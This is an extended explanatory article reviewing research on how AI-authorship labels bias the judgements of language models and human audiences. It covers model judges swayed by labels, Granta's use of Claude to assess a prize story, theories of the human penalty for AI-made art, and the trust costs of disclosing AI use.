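Haverals and Martin describe the bias as similar in size across these tests, but it was about a third smaller with the plain labels. It was still large, and it persisted even when the AI label came with a prize.

The smaller figure also affects the comparison with people, who never saw the plain labels. About 69% of them were not already familiar with *Exercises in Style*, so Queneau's name may have meant little to them. If the name made no difference to their choices, the fairer comparison is 23.1 points for the models against 13.7 for people, which makes the models about 1.7 times as biased.

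### The same feature praised and faulted

Haverals and Martin asked the models, but not the people, to explain their choices. In the science fiction pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cited Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a sign of imagination when his passage had the human label. When GPT-4's passage had the human label instead, Claude cited the same word as a distraction from the story.

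The models favored text labeled as human-written even when the style had a strict rule. A lipogram avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models still chose it in 64% of trials when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was labeled as AI-written. In one explanation, a model praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the AI label (39%), but with only about thirty people in each group, this difference could be chance.

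Haverals and Martin measured how common such reversals were by comparing 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. Given the overall shift of 25.8 points, the choice must have followed the human label in about 29% of pairs and moved the other way in only about 3%.

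The models' arguments also sometimes changed with the labels. When a model discussed vocabulary under both sets of labels, its argument switched sides 31% of the time. Arguments about formal rules and genre switched almost as often, but those about originality switched only 13% of the time and those about clarity 9%. Three other AI models classified the arguments. Two researchers had first tried the classification on 98 pairs, and they agreed well about rules and vocabulary but poorly about originality, so the originality figure is less reliable.

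At least one argument switched sides in 96% of the pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1% of the other pairs. This is roughly to be expected, because the models chose first and then justified the choice. The explanations therefore add little to the evidence of bias. But they show that a model can make a detailed, confident case for either verdict, so a persuasive explanation is a poor reason to trust the verdict.

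### Newer models and other tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated the Queneau experiment on the models of late 2026. In the closest test, *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the quality of writing from 0 to 10. Popov changed only the filename, which included a person's name, an AI model's name or no information about the author. Popov wrote the first four texts without AI, and AI models wrote the other ninety.

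| Model | Effect of an AI name on Popov's texts | Effect of an AI name on AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The first column compares AI names with a plain filename or Popov's first name, and the second compares them only with human names. The average effects are small, and one is in AI's favour, but the effects on some individual texts are larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average mark for one text varied by 0.85 points depending on the filename, although all its marks for the four texts lay between 2.5 and 6.5.

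These results don't show that newer models no longer have the bias. A filename is easier to overlook than a label printed above a passage, and Popov's models graded one text at a time, so a label couldn't decide between two texts they found equally good.

The task also matters. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 people and eight models rate their trust in answers to health questions. People gave the same answers an average of 3.80 out of 5 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label, and all eight models also gave higher ratings under the human label. The open models whose workings the researchers could inspect gave more attention per word to the label than to the answer. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and a high weight does not prove that the label caused the rating.

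In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of online comments with authorship labels. People gave comments with faulty reasoning about 3.4 out of 5 when the label said a person had written them, and 2.5 when it said an AI had. The models' ratings did not differ reliably between any two labels.

Two of those models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the eight that trusted health answers more when they were labeled as human. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had shown the bias in the Queneau experiment. The same model can therefore be influenced by a label in one task and largely ignore it in another. A plausible reason is that an author's identity helps determine whether advice deserves trust but doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. Literary style has no standard as firm as soundness, so the label may influence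 judgments of style more.

### Where the bias might come from

Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from people in two ways. Models learn from human writing, in which phrases such as "AI-generated" may often appear near criticism. Companies then train them on people's preferences between answers, which may teach them to defer to human judgement or repeat users' likely attitudes. Sun and colleagues also warn that preference training may pass on people's reliance on labels. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them.

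One result suggests that a learned dislike of AI work can't be the whole explanation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked twenty story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of two hundred. The models wrote no prose, so a judge could not recognise a model's style. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

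Both labels credit the selection to an AI, but the first raised the models' scores and the second lowered them, compared with the scores they gave without labels. The models may have learned a broader tendency to favour some sources over others, since a simple bias against AI work would have lowered scores under both labels. Chae and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the name "Claude" raised scores for blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them.

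Researchers could test the role of preference training by giving the same model the Queneau task, with plain labels, before and after that training. If the bias appeared only afterwards, preference training would be the likely cause. If the bias was already present before it, the original training text would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also train two copies of a model on people's preferences between the same pairs of stories, one with ratings from people who saw author labels and the other with ratings from people who did not. A larger bias in the first copy would show that people's reactions to labels can pass into a model through their ratings. Researchers could test the role of the original training text by training small models with and without writing about AI-made art.

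### Granta's question to Claude

Asking a model who wrote a text differs from asking how good it is, because authorship has a correct answer. A model that is swayed by authorship labels when it judges quality may still be good at recognising AI text. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, made very few mistakes in the test by Desai and colleagues described earlier. But one model's accuracy in a controlled test is weak evidence of how accurate another model will be in a single conversation.

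In May 2026, the British literary magazine Granta gave Claude Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" and asked whether it was AI-generated. The story had won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for the Caribbean, and readers had accused Nazir of using AI to write it. Granta publishes the prize's winning stories on its website but does not choose them. In a statement, Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), quoted Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

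The answer ended more cautiously. It pointed to a few passages, including one about a morning greeting and another about an acre of land, whose odd, specific details AI seldom produces unless asked. It said that any "human core" was most likely in those passages and that AI had elaborated on it. Overall, the answer suggested a mixture of human and AI writing.

News reports gave different impressions of Claude's answer. Global Voices quoted only the conclusion, which on its own sounds like a finding against Nazir. *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize* said that Claude "equivocated" and thought the story was probably neither pure AI nor entirely human. This is closer to the full answer, but it changes "almost certainly" to "probably". Neither report establishes that AI wrote the story.

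Rausing drew no firm conclusion either. She said Granta might never know whether the judges had rewarded AI plagiarism, and the AI critique might be biased. But she called AI the most efficient tool available for revealing AI text, "beyond human hunches". That may be true of some systems, but she gave no evidence in her statement that it was true of this one.

The main problem is that the statement has no error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude gives this kind of answer for 90% of stories written with AI. If it also does so for 30% of stories written without AI, the answer triples the odds that AI was used. If it does so for only 1% of them, the answer multiplies the odds by ninety. The word "almost" in Claude's answer doesn't help readers tell which case is closer to the truth, because a model's stated confidence is not a measured success rate.

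The statement also leaves out the version of Claude, the full wording of the question and whether anyone asked more than once. These details can affect the answer. In one of Popov's checks, adding Claude's name to the filename raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average mark for an economics answer from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt. When the model received the text as an uploaded file through Anthropic's software, the same change lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. Popov was measuring quality, but answers about authorship could depend just as much on how someone asks the question. Granta's question also mentioned AI generation, which may have encouraged Claude to look for signs of it.

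Claude's comments on particular passages may make its answer seem better supported than it is. The models in the Queneau experiment also pointed to specific words, then used the same words to argue the opposite when the labels changed. Nobody outside Nazir's home could check whether the passages Claude singled out were the human ones. The conclusion is also vague, since "not produced unaided" could cover anything from a grammar check to a complete machine draft.

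Granta could have learned more by asking Claude the same question about other stories. The prize's Caribbean winners from before ChatGPT existed would have shown how often Claude wrongly suspects comparable human work. Stories that people wrote with known amounts of AI help would have shown how often it catches AI use and whether it can pick out the human passages. Each story would need several fresh conversations, with the author's name removed and web search switched off. Older winners might be in Claude's training data, so unpublished stories with reliable records of how they were written would make a better comparison.

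## Why people care who made a work, and whether that is a bias

An AI label can lower people's ratings of a poem or painting by changing how they perceive it, even though the work is the same. They may infer that the maker put in less effort, find the work less authentic, sense less intention behind it, become less absorbed in it, or believe that only humans can create. These explanations are hard to separate because a single label changes many impressions at once. In Bellaiche and colleagues' study of paintings, *Humans versus AI*, the "human-created" label raised ratings for emotion, story, meaning, effort and time as well as for liking.

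### Effort as a sign of quality

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a work's quality by how much effort it seems to have taken, which is often easier to guess than the quality itself. Kruger and colleagues (2004) tested it with a poem, some paintings, and medieval arms and armour, and varied how much effort the makers had supposedly put in, according to the encyclopedia entry *Effort heuristic*. In the poem experiment, as Big Think describes it, half the participants heard that the poem had taken four hours to write, and the other half heard a longer time. People tended to give higher ratings to work they thought had taken more effort.

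Judging a work by how long it took to make is somewhat reasonable. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, points out that paintings and books usually improve when their makers take longer over them, though inspiration sometimes produces something excellent quickly. But this rule comes from experience with human work. A person who wrote a story in six minutes probably didn't revise it, whereas a model's speed is poor evidence of its story's quality.

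The evidence for the heuristic is also weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, describes how Ziano and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce two of the three original experiments. They reproduced the result for paintings, but the poem experiment, which is closest to the experiments on AI fiction, failed to replicate the first time and gave mixed results the second.

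People don't always take effort as a sign of quality, either. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that people inferred quality from effort only when they were thinking of good art as something that takes effort, and not when they were thinking of it as a matter of talent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, studied twenty drawings from a test of everyday creativity and reported an "effort-derogation effect", the reverse of the usual tendency to rate work more highly when it took more effort.

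### "Know Your Author"

Todasco and Cesare measured perceived effort and ratings in the same experiment. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summer stories of about 200 words each. Each American participant read one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or to nobody. Participants rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it. They also estimated how long the author had spent on it. The researchers recruited 300 people and kept the 254 who remembered the author line and correctly answered a question about the story.

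| Author line | Readers | Average rating (1 to 7) | Typical estimate of time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 77 | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 83 | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The estimated times are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous guesses, from the 234 people who gave a usable answer. Readers thought J. Taylor had spent about 23 times as long as Claude on the same text, but the labels made no reliable difference to any of the four ratings. Stories with no author line scored lowest, although Todasco and Cesare had expected them to score in the middle.

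The experiment was too small to rule out the usual AI penalty. In Raj and colleagues' sixteen experiments, the penalty averaged 0.24 standard deviations, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary. When researchers compare two groups, the typical random error in the difference, also in standard deviations, is roughly:

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = √(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.16

By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times this error, or about 0.31. A true penalty of 0.24 would reach that threshold only if chance exaggerated it, which would happen about one time in three. If the researchers also corrected for testing four ratings, as they had planned, the chance would fall to about one in six. To detect a penalty of 0.24 four times out of five, they would have needed about 270 readers per group:

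n ≈ 2 × (2.8 / 0.24)² ≈ 272

With groups of this size, Todasco and Cesare could reliably detect only a penalty of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the usual size. They say that the experiment could detect medium effects but not small ones.

They observed a difference of 0.20 points in J. Taylor's favour, with a margin of error of about 0.44 points either way. This is compatible with no penalty and with the usual penalty, which would be about 0.34 points on this scale, so the result doesn't contradict Raj and colleagues.

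In the experiment, readers who thought the story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more under every label, with an overall correlation of 0.29. This looks like the effort heuristic, but enjoying a story may also lead people to guess that it took longer to write.

The results for the two stories differ. For *The Endless Summer*, the researchers' analysis implied that readers who thought Claude had written the story should have enjoyed it about one point less out of seven, because they thought less effort had gone into it. Those readers actually enjoyed it very slightly more. If perceived effort drove enjoyment, something else about the AI label must have raised enjoyment by more than a point, which seems unlikely.

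For the other story, *Firefly Summer*, enjoyment did fall by roughly the predicted amount, about half a point. But the researchers excluded readers who couldn't recall the author line, and these made up 27% of those who saw *Firefly Summer* under J. Taylor's name, compared with 12% elsewhere. If some forgot the name because the story struck them as machine-made, excluding them would have raised J. Taylor's average. A better test would keep the AI label and randomly vary how long readers think someone spent steering and revising the story. Todasco and Cesare also recommend varying perceived effort directly.

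### Authenticity and the maker's hand

Authenticity has the strongest statistical support of these explanations. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, it accounted for about 0.29 of an average fall of 0.33 points, though this estimate is based on a correlation. The word is also vague, since a work might be authentic because its stated origin is true, because it expresses something its maker felt, or because the maker's own hands produced it.

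In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom tested whether it matters that a maker works by hand. In one of their five experiments, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either by hand or with machinery (described in Jarrett, 2012, *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*). People valued the handmade sculpture much more highly than the machine-assisted one, but the method made far less difference for the furniture. If people had simply been rewarding effort, the method should have mattered for both.

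According to *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014), Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith argue in later work that the difference arises because people see an artwork, but not a hammer, as an extension of its creator.

Physical contact can't explain the penalty for fiction, however. Novelists don't usually touch the printed copies of their stories, so in this respect those copies are no different from printed copies of ChatGPT's stories. If authenticity matters to readers of fiction, it must be for another reason, perhaps because they want the words to come from someone's experience.

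### The sense that someone meant it

People credit a human artist with more feeling than an AI. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* reports an experiment with 249 participants. Those who thought the artist was human rated the artist's sensitivity at 5.84 on average, while those who thought it was an AI rated it at 4.03. Those who thought the artist was human also reported being more moved (4.09 versus 3.17), though in standard deviations this gap was about half the gap in sensitivity. These results fit the idea that art moves people more when they think its maker felt something, but a general dislike of AI art could also explain both gaps.

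The reverse could also happen, with people concluding that a human made a work because it moved them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether each of fifty pictures, 26 of them made by AI, was human-made. Participants then named a favourite, which they had judged to be human-made 76.6% of the time. Other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern appeared for all fifty pictures and was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones, so it can't come only from people recognising famous paintings.

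Participants chose their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have picked from those they had already called human. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues reanalysed part of Porter and Machery's poetry research, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human", for both AI and human poems. Because the rating came first, the answer could not have influenced it, though an unspoken suspicion about who wrote the poem still could have.

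Chen and colleagues describe one possible explanation, the "beauty-is-human" inference, in which people who are moved by a work conclude that a mind with something to say must have made it. They suggest testing this by pointing out to people some incidental reason for their pleasure. If people are using pleasure as evidence of a human maker, learning of that reason should weaken the link between their pleasure and their belief that a human made the work.

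People who disliked AI art made this mistake about as often as people who liked it. In every group, from the most hostile to the most favourable, between 34% and 41% of people chose an AI-made favourite that they thought was human-made. The most negative participants chose AI pictures less often than the most positive ones (47% against 60%), but when they did, they were more likely to believe a person had made the picture.

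### Immersion and beliefs about creativity

The label may also interfere with how people read fiction. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* describes in more detail the University of Florida research mentioned earlier, led by Haoran Chu. The researchers used human and ChatGPT versions of three stories, one of about 1,100 words and two health stories of about 480, and sometimes swapped the labels. Readers who thought AI had written a story were less absorbed in it and found more to disagree with. Chu notes that absorbed readers tend to become less guarded. A reader looking for signs of AI may stay guarded and never become absorbed.

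Abel and Johnson found that readers who knew about ChatGPT were less likely to remember who had spoken a line, which fits this account. But readers report how absorbed they were after finishing the story, so a low absorption score may be another result of the penalty instead of its cause. Immersion is also a less plausible explanation for a lower rating of a painting that someone looks at for a few seconds.

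The last explanation concerns what people believe about creativity in general. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four experiments by Kobe Millet and colleagues. Participants compared two works, one labeled as made by a human and the other as made by AI, but in fact both were made by people or both by AI. One experiment used music with 206 Dutch students, two used paintings with 298 and 404 British residents, and one used posters with another 800. In all four, people felt less awe at the work with the AI label.

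In the experiment with 404 people, this difference came entirely from those who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. With the posters, the difference was larger among people with that belief. But Millet and colleagues measured the belief and couldn't assign it at random, so it may not have caused the difference. For example, someone who dislikes AI because it threatens illustrators' jobs might be readier to agree that machines can't create.

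### The argument over forgery

Even a complete explanation of the penalty would not settle whether it is a mistake. Philosophers argued about a similar question in forgery long before generative AI. In 1937, a museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a leading authority praised as Vermeer's masterpiece. It was actually by Han van Meegeren, whose own work critics had dismissed. He confessed after the war, while on trial for selling a Dutch national treasure to the enemy. People no longer admired the painting in the same way, although it looked exactly as it had before.

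In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton reports that Alfred Lessing and the writer Arthur Koestler thought a painting's origin made no difference to its aesthetic merit. Koestler considered people confused or snobbish if they paid a fortune for an original drawing but had no interest in a copy they couldn't tell from it. By the same reasoning, someone who changes their rating of a work after seeing an AI label must have been wrong either before or after, because the words or pixels are the same.

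One reply, from Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), is that someone who can't see any difference between an original and a forgery may learn to see one, and knowing that the two differ is a reason to look more closely. This applies fairly well to AI text in general, since heavy users of AI can detect differences that most readers miss. It doesn't justify the penalty in the label experiments, where only the label differs. Goodman also thought that a poem can't be forged the way a painting can, because any correctly spelled copy is the same poem.

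Dutton replies that every artwork is the result of a performance, something a person did within certain limits. He imagines a listener, Smith, who is dazzled by a pianist's speed in a recording of Liszt. Smith then learns that the pianist played slowly and engineers sped up the recording. The sound is the same, but Smith loses his enthusiasm. Dutton thinks this is reasonable because Smith had been admiring what he thought a pianist could do with ten fingers. For Dutton, the problem with a forgery is that it misrepresents what the artist achieved.

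On this account, an honestly labeled AI story is not a forgery, because it misrepresents nothing. Readers may still admire it less if they think its maker achieved less. They may also learn to appreciate the skill of someone who steers a model well, just as Smith might learn to appreciate the engineers' skill.

Dutton's argument doesn't justify lowering every rating, though, because knowing a work's origin should change only some judgements. He borrows an example from John Dewey, in which people take an object for a primitive artefact until they learn that natural forces shaped it by accident. They can still call it jagged, fragile or perhaps even graceful, but no longer witty or economical, because those words describe what a maker did.

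People seem to value art partly as a performance. In another of Newman and Bloom's experiments, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Those who heard that two artists had chosen the scene by coincidence valued the paintings about equally. Those who heard that one artist had copied the other gave the copy an especially low value and the original an especially high one. Both groups heard that only one of each painting existed, so rarity can't explain the difference. But participants may have been guessing what buyers would pay, and even if people commonly value art as a performance, they aren't necessarily justified in doing so.

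The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market depends on a norm of authenticity that is often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction". If she is right, high prices for originals are weak evidence that originals have some special merit. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophy paper, argues that even if valuing contact with an artist comes from magical thinking, it doesn't clearly lead to wrong judgements about art. Dutton's argument can survive Adler's criticism because it depends on whether the pianist actually played at that speed, not on prices or contact.

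### Four cases

Whether a line of a sonnet has the right pattern of stresses doesn't depend on who wrote it, and where the pattern is debatable, the author's identity doesn't settle it. Lessing and Koestler are plainly right about this judgement, and Dutton has no reason to disagree. Knowing that AI wrote the sonnet might reasonably make a reader less impressed that it scans, since regular metre may be harder for a person than for a model, but it shouldn't change the reader's judgement of whether it scans.

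A grief memoir is different because its central claim is that the writer lost someone they loved. If a chatbot invented the loss, that claim is false, and readers have a good reason to think less of the book, however well it is written. They would have the same reason if a human had invented the loss, so the objection is to the missing experience, not to AI itself. A widow who used AI to tidy her account would still be telling the truth, although some readers might feel the words were no longer quite hers. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), an analysis of 990 evaluations, found that disclosing AI use damaged readers' impressions of the writer most in social and interpersonal writing. Readers complained of lost sincerity and reduced effort, which suggests that they care more about who wrote something when it is personal.

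Someone buying a stock illustration, such as a teapot for a café's leaflet, mainly needs a clear and attractive picture. The illustration is therefore more like the furniture in Newman and Bloom's experiment than the sculpture. A buyer who finds the teapot less clear after learning that AI drew it is mistaken. But it isn't a mistake to find the picture perfectly clear and still prefer to pay an illustrator, because that preference is about where the money goes.

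Someone who commissions a portrait usually pays for an artist's time and attention as well as for the picture. If the artist secretly has AI produce it, the customer hasn't received what they paid for, even if the result is identical to what the artist would have painted. Lessing and Koestler's argument seems weakest here, because the artist's own work is part of the agreement. Still, finding out about the AI doesn't change how closely the portrait resembles the sitter, so it shouldn't change the customer's opinion of the likeness.

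### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call the AI penalty a bias may mean that audiences are wrong about who made a work, that audiences prefer human makers, or that audiences' beliefs about the maker affect judgements that should not depend on the maker. The experiments support these claims to different degrees.

The guessing experiments show that people often have false beliefs about a work's maker, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that liking a work may encourage them. In label experiments, researchers often create the false belief themselves. Readers who thought J. Taylor had spent over two hours on a story by Claude were wrong, but their estimate was sensible given what they had been told.

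A preference for human makers needn't involve any mistake. Someone can know how two posters were made and want the human one, as they might want handmade bread. Millet and colleagues' participants were less willing to buy the poster with the AI label, and some of Abel and Johnson's participants said they would pay more for a human story. Both results are stated preferences, not actual purchases. Acting on such a preference can be unfair, for instance if a prize promises to judge only the text but a judge marks an entry down for a permitted use of AI.

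The strongest criticism is that beliefs about the maker affect judgements they shouldn't. Most label experiments can't establish this, because they ask about enjoyment, creativity or worth. A reader who enjoys a story less after seeing an AI label is not mistaken about that, and one who calls it less creative may be judging the act of making it, which Dutton would consider legitimate.

Narrower questions provide better evidence. In Raj and colleagues' study, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.45 points among people asked to judge a text's objective quality and coherence, compared with 0.40 among those asked to judge its artistry. But both groups answered questions about how appealing the text was, so people may have rated it by how much they liked it. Labels also shifted judgements of style in Haverals and Martin's experiment, though some participants may have thought Queneau was the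 best authority on his own exercises.

The clearest case of leakage comes from Nahar and colleagues, whose participants rated the logic of faulty comments higher when the label named a human author, although an argument is no sounder because a person made it. The study used online comments, and nobody seems to have run an equally clean test on creative work. Researchers could give readers the same sonnet with randomly chosen author labels, then ask how many lines break the metre and how much they admire the poet's achievement. If only the admiration fell under the AI label, the readers would be behaving as Dutton recommends. If they also counted more broken lines, the label would have affected a judgement that has nothing to do with the author.

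## How belief in AI use lowers trust in the creator

AI use may be relevant to a poet's skill, effort and honesty even when the poem is just as good. Several researchers have therefore asked people about the work and its creator separately.

### When the creator loses and the work does not

In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, Google researcher Rae (2024) had 1,641 participants each read three texts of the same kind, either news articles, travel descriptions, health articles or jokes. People had written all the texts, but Rae randomly labelled one with an invented author's name, one with a name and the words "with AI assistance", and one as "AI-generated". Participants rated each text from 1 to 5.

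| Average rating | Person alone | Person with AI help | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's qualifications | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Effort | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Satisfaction | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |

The labels had no significant effect on how original, trustworthy or well presented people found the texts, or on how likely they were to share them. Rae concluded that telling people about AI use may damage a creator's relationship with followers without helping anyone judge the content.

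The results only partly support that conclusion. Participants rated a creator with AI help only 0.08 points lower on qualifications, and the overall test for that rating, one of several Rae tested, barely reached significance (p = 0.047). The "AI-generated" label named no person, so its lower score is poor evidence of how people judge an author. Participants were also less satisfied with texts when the label mentioned AI, but satisfaction at least partly reflects their opinion of the text rather than the creator.

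In McGuire's research on chair designs, startup pitches and advertisements, evaluators thought that people who had worked with AI had put in less effort than people who had worked with another person. They therefore saw the AI users as less competent and less warm, trusted them less, and were less inclined to see them as leaders. Both groups had a partner, so shared credit alone can't explain the difference. Evaluators who knew a lot about AI, such as AI developers, judged the AI users less harshly.

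People also judge someone's character by whether they used AI. In the four studies of *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, 1,219 people in three countries compared someone who completed a task with AI to someone who completed it without AI. They judged the AI user to be less moral, less attractive as a partner and less deserving of the result. Perceived effort again accounted for the differences.

Belief in AI use may lower evaluators' opinion of the creator more than their opinion of the work because they can inspect a chair design but know almost nothing about the designer, so one fact about how the designer worked counts for a lot. But in Raj and colleagues' experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of short fiction, so readers may think less of both a novelist and the novel.

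### What disclosure and exposure cost

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports thirteen experiments comparing trust in people and organisations that disclosed AI use with trust in others that did not. The people being judged included supervisors, professors, analysts and creatives. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part and that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment.

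The clearest figure for creative work is that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure of AI use. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. An AI label lowered ratings of short fiction by 6.2%, but this is hard to compare with the designers' 20% because the rating scales differ. A fall from 5 to 4 on a scale that starts at 1 is 20%. If the scale started at 0 instead, the same fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25%.

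Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output, but trust still fell. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. A general dislike of algorithms did not account for the drop. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

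Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running an AI detector, than when the creator disclosed it. This is presumably because exposure also shows that the creator kept quiet about it. A creator who had denied using AI might lose even more trust for having lied. The published summaries give no figure for the difference between disclosure and exposure, although its size matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to stay silent.

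Other researchers have found cases in which AI help lowers trust only slightly or not at all. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a short argument for remote work by someone called JT. Some read it as a work email and others as a social media post. They then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present his or her thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's help. Finally, they rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

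| Who wrote the text | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

AI help lowered JT's rating by 0.79 points in the post but only 0.15 in the email, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People may expect a post to be in someone's own voice and care less about the voice of an office email. But the researchers also changed the tone and layout to suit each medium, so the setting may not be the only reason the results differed. When AI had written everything, JT's rating fell by about 1.4 points in both.

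These figures may be closer to what people think of AI use itself, apart from any credit for honesty or blame for concealment. The researchers revealed the AI use, and JT neither admitted nor hid it, so this was neither disclosure nor exposure.

Sahebi and colleagues also asked everyone how important it is to disclose AI help with writing, and the average answer was 5.40 out of 7, well above neutral. They then asked how a disclosure would change people's view of a text. The average answer was 4.17, where 4 meant no change and higher numbers meant a more positive view. On average, then, people expected no penalty, though those who had just learned of JT's AI use often imposed one. Part of this mismatch may arise because the question asked about the text and not its author. The researchers call the conflict between wanting disclosure and penalising it a "disclosure paradox".

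Journalism provides another exception. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and varied how much AI had contributed. The researchers concluded that only some disclosures create a conflict between openness and trust. The loss of trust is therefore common but not automatic, and a novelist can't safely predict it from an experiment on office email.

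### Why people trust AI users less

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, propose that people react to a disclosure in two steps. First, they judge typicality, noticing that using AI isn't how people normally do the job. This leads them to question commitment (whether the person is putting in the effort and care the job requires) and authenticity (whether the result reflects the person's own judgement). These doubts then reduce trust.

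To see whether people have such concerns, the researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about her disclosure and explained them. They wrote mostly about typicality when asked whether her conduct was common practice, and mostly about authenticity when asked whether it was right and sincere. When asked whether she was doing her job properly, they wrote mostly about commitment, with complaints such as "taking the easy route".

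These answers are weak evidence for the theory because people who are asked about sincerity will naturally write about it. Another weakness is that ChatGPT scored the answers, though the researchers reviewed its scores. The study shows that people can express these concerns, but they might not have raised them unprompted.

An experiment with 94 other participants tested the two steps. They imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group, 15% lower than the 2.81 in the other group. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.04 to 0.82 points. A second experiment with the same design gave similar results.

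In Schilke and Reimann's statistical model, the disclosure lowered perceived typicality, lower typicality went with lower perceived commitment and authenticity, and these went with lower trust. As in the mediation analyses of fiction described earlier, only the disclosure was randomly assigned, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves the order of the steps unproven. When they entered all three perceptions as parallel predictors, typicality had almost no link of its own with trust. That fits their theory, in which typicality works through the other two perceptions, but it also fits a simpler theory in which typicality doesn't affect trust.

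If people start to lose trust because AI use seems atypical, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, because fewer people will stop to question a creator's commitment. If people mainly object to low effort or insincerity, the penalty could last long after everyone uses AI. AI use may already be typical among creators. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, about 83% of more than 2,500 creative professionals said they used AI in their work. But the first explanation depends on how common audiences think AI use is, and they may not know such figures. Researchers could show the figures to a random half of readers before an author discloses AI use, then test whether those readers lose less trust in the author.

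The stage at which a creator uses AI also affects how people judge them. *Better Late Than Early* reports twelve experiments in which 5,272 participants judged creators who took AI's suggestions at the beginning or end of their work. Participants judged early users to be 0.61 standard deviations less creative than late users, even when AI contributed the same amount overall. This was partly because early users seemed less authentic and seemed to have made less effort. Consumers also valued early users' products less, and managers rewarded early users less.

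This is almost the reverse of Amazon's rule for books, which is stricter about AI-written drafts than about plots from a chatbot. An author could follow the rule and still disappoint readers who later learned that a chatbot came up with the plot.

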